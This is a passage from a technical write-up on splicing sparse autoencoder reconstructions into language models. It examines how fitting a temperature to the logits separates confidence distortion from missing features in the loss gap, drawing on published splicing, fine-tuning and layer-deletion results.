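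Mattei and Loureiro show that, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment to the logits that never changes the top token. A more general correction could also repair the token ranking, so it would no longer measure confidence alone.

### Why the loss version needs two temperatures

The loss gap compares both models with real text, and the clean model may have the wrong temperature for that text too. Write $L_c(\beta)$ and $L_s(\beta)$ for the clean and spliced models' average losses after rescaling, and fit a multiplier to each. The loss gap is then

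$$\underbrace{\big[L_s(1) - L_s(\beta_s)\big] - \big[L_c(1) - L_c(\beta_c)\big]}_{\text{extra loss from wrong confidence}} + \underbrace{L_s(\beta_s) - L_c(\beta_c)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

Suppose the clean loss is 2.50 nats and a fitted temperature lowers it to 2.48, while the spliced loss falls from 2.70 to 2.64. Rescaling removes 0.06 nats from the spliced loss, but it also removes 0.02 from the clean loss, so confidence distortion accounts for 0.04 of the 0.20-nat gap. This share can be negative if splicing corrects a fault in the clean model's confidence.

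The size of this correction can be estimated without fitting anything. According to Mattei and Loureiro's formulas, the slope of the loss at $\beta = 1$ is the average loss minus the average entropy, and the curvature is the average variance of the logits, $V$. So the best temperature saves roughly

$$\frac{(\text{CE} - H)^2}{2V}.$$

In Baroni and colleagues' tests, the original GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.542 nats and an entropy of 2.396, so it was overconfident on their text. If its logit variance is near the 1.4 estimated for GPT-2 Medium, a temperature of about 1.1 would lower its loss by 0.008 nats. That is a tenth of the 0.081-nat gap that Delisle and Tan measured when they spliced an SAE into GPT-2. This share isn't negligible, but the two figures come from different models and texts.

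The correction is probably larger for chat models. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, call a model calibrated when the entropy of the text it generates equals its loss on human text. They found that instruction tuning lowers the entropy and raises the loss. The base models they tested were miscalibrated in the opposite direction, mainly because errors build up over long generated passages. A splicing test scores each prediction on real text, so this build-up doesn't affect it.

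Existing evaluation runs are large enough for a global fit. Delisle and Tan scored 17,558 predictions for GPT-2. With a logit variance of 1.4, that many independent predictions would determine $\beta$ to within about 0.006. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the estimate should still be good enough. However, they report only cross-entropy, which is not sufficient to fit $\beta$.

### A wrong temperature doesn't imply shrinkage

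A fitted temperature can correct for a missing feature even when every surviving latent has the right strength. Suppose the clean logits are $(2, 1, 0)$ and one feature contributes $(0.5, 0.25, 0)$ of them. If the SAE leaves this feature out and the final normalization divisor hardly changes, the logits become $(1.5, 0.75, 0)$. Multiplying them by 4/3 restores the clean logits.

This pattern may be common, since several components of a model often support the same prediction, and losing one makes the model less confident in that prediction without changing it. Losing a feature that favored the alternatives would instead make the model too confident.

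Shrinkage can also contribute to the remainder, because it is uneven across latents and so changes the spacing of the logits and sometimes their order. The split therefore separates two kinds of damage to the output, but doesn't show how much of either comes from shrinkage or from missing features. Readers could easily misread a result such as "40% removed by temperature" as "40% due to shrinkage".

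### Holding the final divisor at its clean value

A further control isolates one way the splice can distort confidence, which is by changing the divisor in the final normalization. It records the clean model's divisor $S$ for every token and uses those values in the spliced run in place of that run's own divisors $S'$. Stolfo and colleagues applied the same method to single neurons. The control fixes only this last divisor, so the splice's effects on the intermediate layers still reach the output.

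In a model with RMSNorm and no cap on its logits, this doesn't even require a second spliced run. Changing the divisor rescales the token's logits:

$$z_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{S'}{S}\, z_{\text{spliced}}.$$

Holding the divisor fixed therefore changes the temperature at each token by an amount that the model determines, rather than a fit. It cannot do better than the best per-token fit, but it has no free parameters that could absorb unrelated errors. Combining it with a global temperature gives four main patterns.

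| Global temperature | Clean divisor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removes much | Removes much | The final vector has the wrong length in a consistent direction, for example because the SAE lost part of the unembedding null space |
| Removes little | Removes much | The length is wrong, but some tokens become overconfident and others underconfident |
| Removes much | Doesn't help | The evidence for the preferred tokens has become weaker or stronger overall |
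| Removes little | Doesn't help | Most of the damage is in the ranking or spacing of the tokens |

In the last two rows, using the clean divisor may make the output worse. If a last-layer SAE shortens every activation to 85% of its original length, the normalization corrects for this, but using the clean divisor would shrink every logit by 15%.

The earlier last-layer reconstruction omits a fifth of the squared length, and suppose the clean logit gap is 2. If the missing component contributed nothing to the gap, the spliced gap is 2.24, and using the clean divisor brings it back to 2. If the component contributed 0.5, the spliced gap is 1.68, and the clean divisor lowers it to 1.5, further from the clean value. A fitted temperature would restore the gap to 2 in both cases, although only the first error is purely an effect of length.

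Even this doesn't show whether the penalty or a missing feature changed the length. To find out, one would have to refit the strengths of the active latents, as in the earlier repair experiments, and measure the split again. Any confidence distortion that disappears after the refit came from the strengths. Gurnee found that shortening the whole residual vector did almost no harm, so the interesting cases are those where some latents shrink more than others.

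### What published splices report

No published study appears to report the output entropy, a fitted temperature, or a split of the loss gap into confidence distortion and missing features for an ordinary splice of SAE reconstructions into a language model. Studies usually report the share of cross-entropy recovered and the KL divergence from the original model's output, as *SharedSAE* (2026) does.

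Gao and colleagues provide weak, indirect evidence about confidence distortion. As they made the SAEs larger with L0 fixed, the KL and the loss gap both followed clean power laws in the squared error. A confidence error that stayed the same size while the reconstructions improved should have caused deviations from those power laws. One that shrank along with the rest of the error would not have, so these results can't rule it out.

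Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating confidence distortion from missing features in *ScopeSAE*, but do not fully do so. For each token, they find the layer whose vector the prediction depends on most, and they train a single TopK SAE on the selected vectors. Splicing its reconstructions into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents, lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They believe nobody had reported such an improvement for SAEs, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had seen a 0.14-nat drop at one site in Gemma-7B.

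Zeng and colleagues call the effect a sharpening of the prediction. They found that the SAE amplifies the part of each vector that most affects the next token's probability and discards some of the rest. Adding the discarded part back raised the loss by 0.33 nats. The improvement remained when they chose the layers using the model's own top token instead of the true next token, so it doesn't depend on knowing the true token.

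But a lower loss doesn't show that the output became sharper. The test ran Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on raw web text, where an instruction-tuned model may well be overconfident, so making it less confident could also have lowered the loss. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the clean model's output, the improvement vanished and splicing in the SAE raised the loss by 0.07 nats. One would expect this if the SAE had been compensating for a fault in the clean model, whether the model had been overconfident or underconfident.

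Temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The reported KL was 495, compared with 109 for the TopK SAE. If these figures use the same averaging as the paper's training code, which sums over the tokens of a passage, 495 is about 0.97 nats per token. By the quadratic approximation, moving to the best temperature produces a KL about equal to the loss it saves, here 0.20 nats, so something else must also have changed. Zeng and colleagues measure entropy when they steer individual latents, but they report only the absolute change, which doesn't show whether entropy rose or fell. Fitting one temperature to the clean model and one to the spliced model would largely settle the question.

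### Training on the output

End-to-end training of an SAE minimises the KL between the clean and spliced outputs instead of the squared error, so it should remove a global confidence error. If the SAE can scale all the logits together, for instance by changing its decoder bias along a null-space direction, then at the end of training no such change can lower the KL further, and a fitted global $\beta$ should be close to 1.

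Karvonen's short fine-tuning on KL and squared error gives a rough upper bound on how much of the loss gap comes from global temperature error in SAEs trained on squared error. The fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the gap, so if it fixed the global temperature, temperature error caused at most that much. The true share could be much smaller, because better features may account for most of the gain. It could also be larger, because the squared-error term may have kept the fine-tuning from fully correcting the temperature. Confidence errors that differ between tokens could have survived the fine-tuning too.

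Low-rank adaptation gives a similar figure. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the SAE and trained small additions to the language model's weights to make the spliced model's output match the clean model's. This closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for Lieberum and colleagues' Gemma SAEs. Those SAEs have no L1 penalty, so a large correctable error exists even without shrinkage. It is less clear what the adapters corrected, because they can change later layers to compensate for a missing feature as well as to rescale the output.

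One comparison is evidence against a purely global confidence error. Karvonen found that adapters placed only in the layers after the SAE recovered much less of the loss than fine-tuning the SAE did. Those later layers should be able to change the output's temperature, so adapting them should have worked nearly as well if temperature were the main problem.

Training on the output also changes what the SAE learns. Karvonen's fully end-to-end SAEs had similar losses to the fine-tuned ones but scored noticeably lower on several SAEBench tests of their latents, which suggests they had learned different features. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone, the loss was nearly the same as with KL and squared error together, but the squared error was much worse. Comparing an end-to-end SAE with an ordinary one therefore doesn't isolate the effect on confidence.

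A cleaner test would fit a temperature to the same SAE before and after the short fine-tuning. If the easily corrected error is global confidence distortion, fitting the temperature before fine-tuning should reduce the loss about as much as the fine-tuning does, and fitting it afterwards should barely reduce the loss.

### A temperature repair in a model with missing layers

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) applies the global fit described above to a model with deleted layers instead of an SAE. Khan and Tiwari deleted the top layers of Laya, a 28-layer model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and a question and gives each of several answer options a probability. They then fitted a single temperature on some sets of questions to bring the shortened model's probabilities as close as possible, in KL, to the full model's, and tested it on another set. The paper also includes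 two other kinds of compression for comparison.

| Change to the model | Decisions changed | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers deleted | 0.4% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| 6 layers deleted | 0.7% | 39.2% | 3.6% |
| 8 layers deleted | 2.4% | 55.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 layers deleted | 5.1% | 59.6% | 4.1% |
| 12 layers deleted | 40.6% | 34.8% | 28.4% |
| A quarter of MLP neurons removed | 35.5% | 15.9% | 13.2% |
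| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% |

With six layers removed, the model still chose the same answer as the full model more than 99% of the time, but its probabilities were far too flat. Adjusting a single temperature parameter brought its calibration error slightly below the full model's 5.9%. With twelve layers removed, many of the model's answers had changed, and adjusting the temperature helped little.

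The result also shows why the clean model needs its own fit. The full model was badly overconfident on public benchmark questions. Deleting six layers flattened the probabilities, which happened to offset the overconfidence and cut the calibration error from 20.0% to 7.5%. Matching the shortened model to the full one then raised the error to 11.3%.

Laya isn't a next-token predictor, and Khan and Tiwari report calibration error but not what share of the KL or loss the temperature removed. The number of layers that could be removed also depended on the model. Deleting six layers changed 3.7% of Laya's decisions when the benchmark questions were included, but 21.4% in a similar model built on a different encoder.

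Removing neurons may be a better comparison for an SAE that misses features, because both remove part of a layer's contribution and leave the layer in place. Fitting a temperature repaired little of the damage from removing neurons. The model with removed neurons was overconfident and had a fitted temperature of 1.73, whereas the model missing six layers was underconfident and had a fitted temperature of 0.24.
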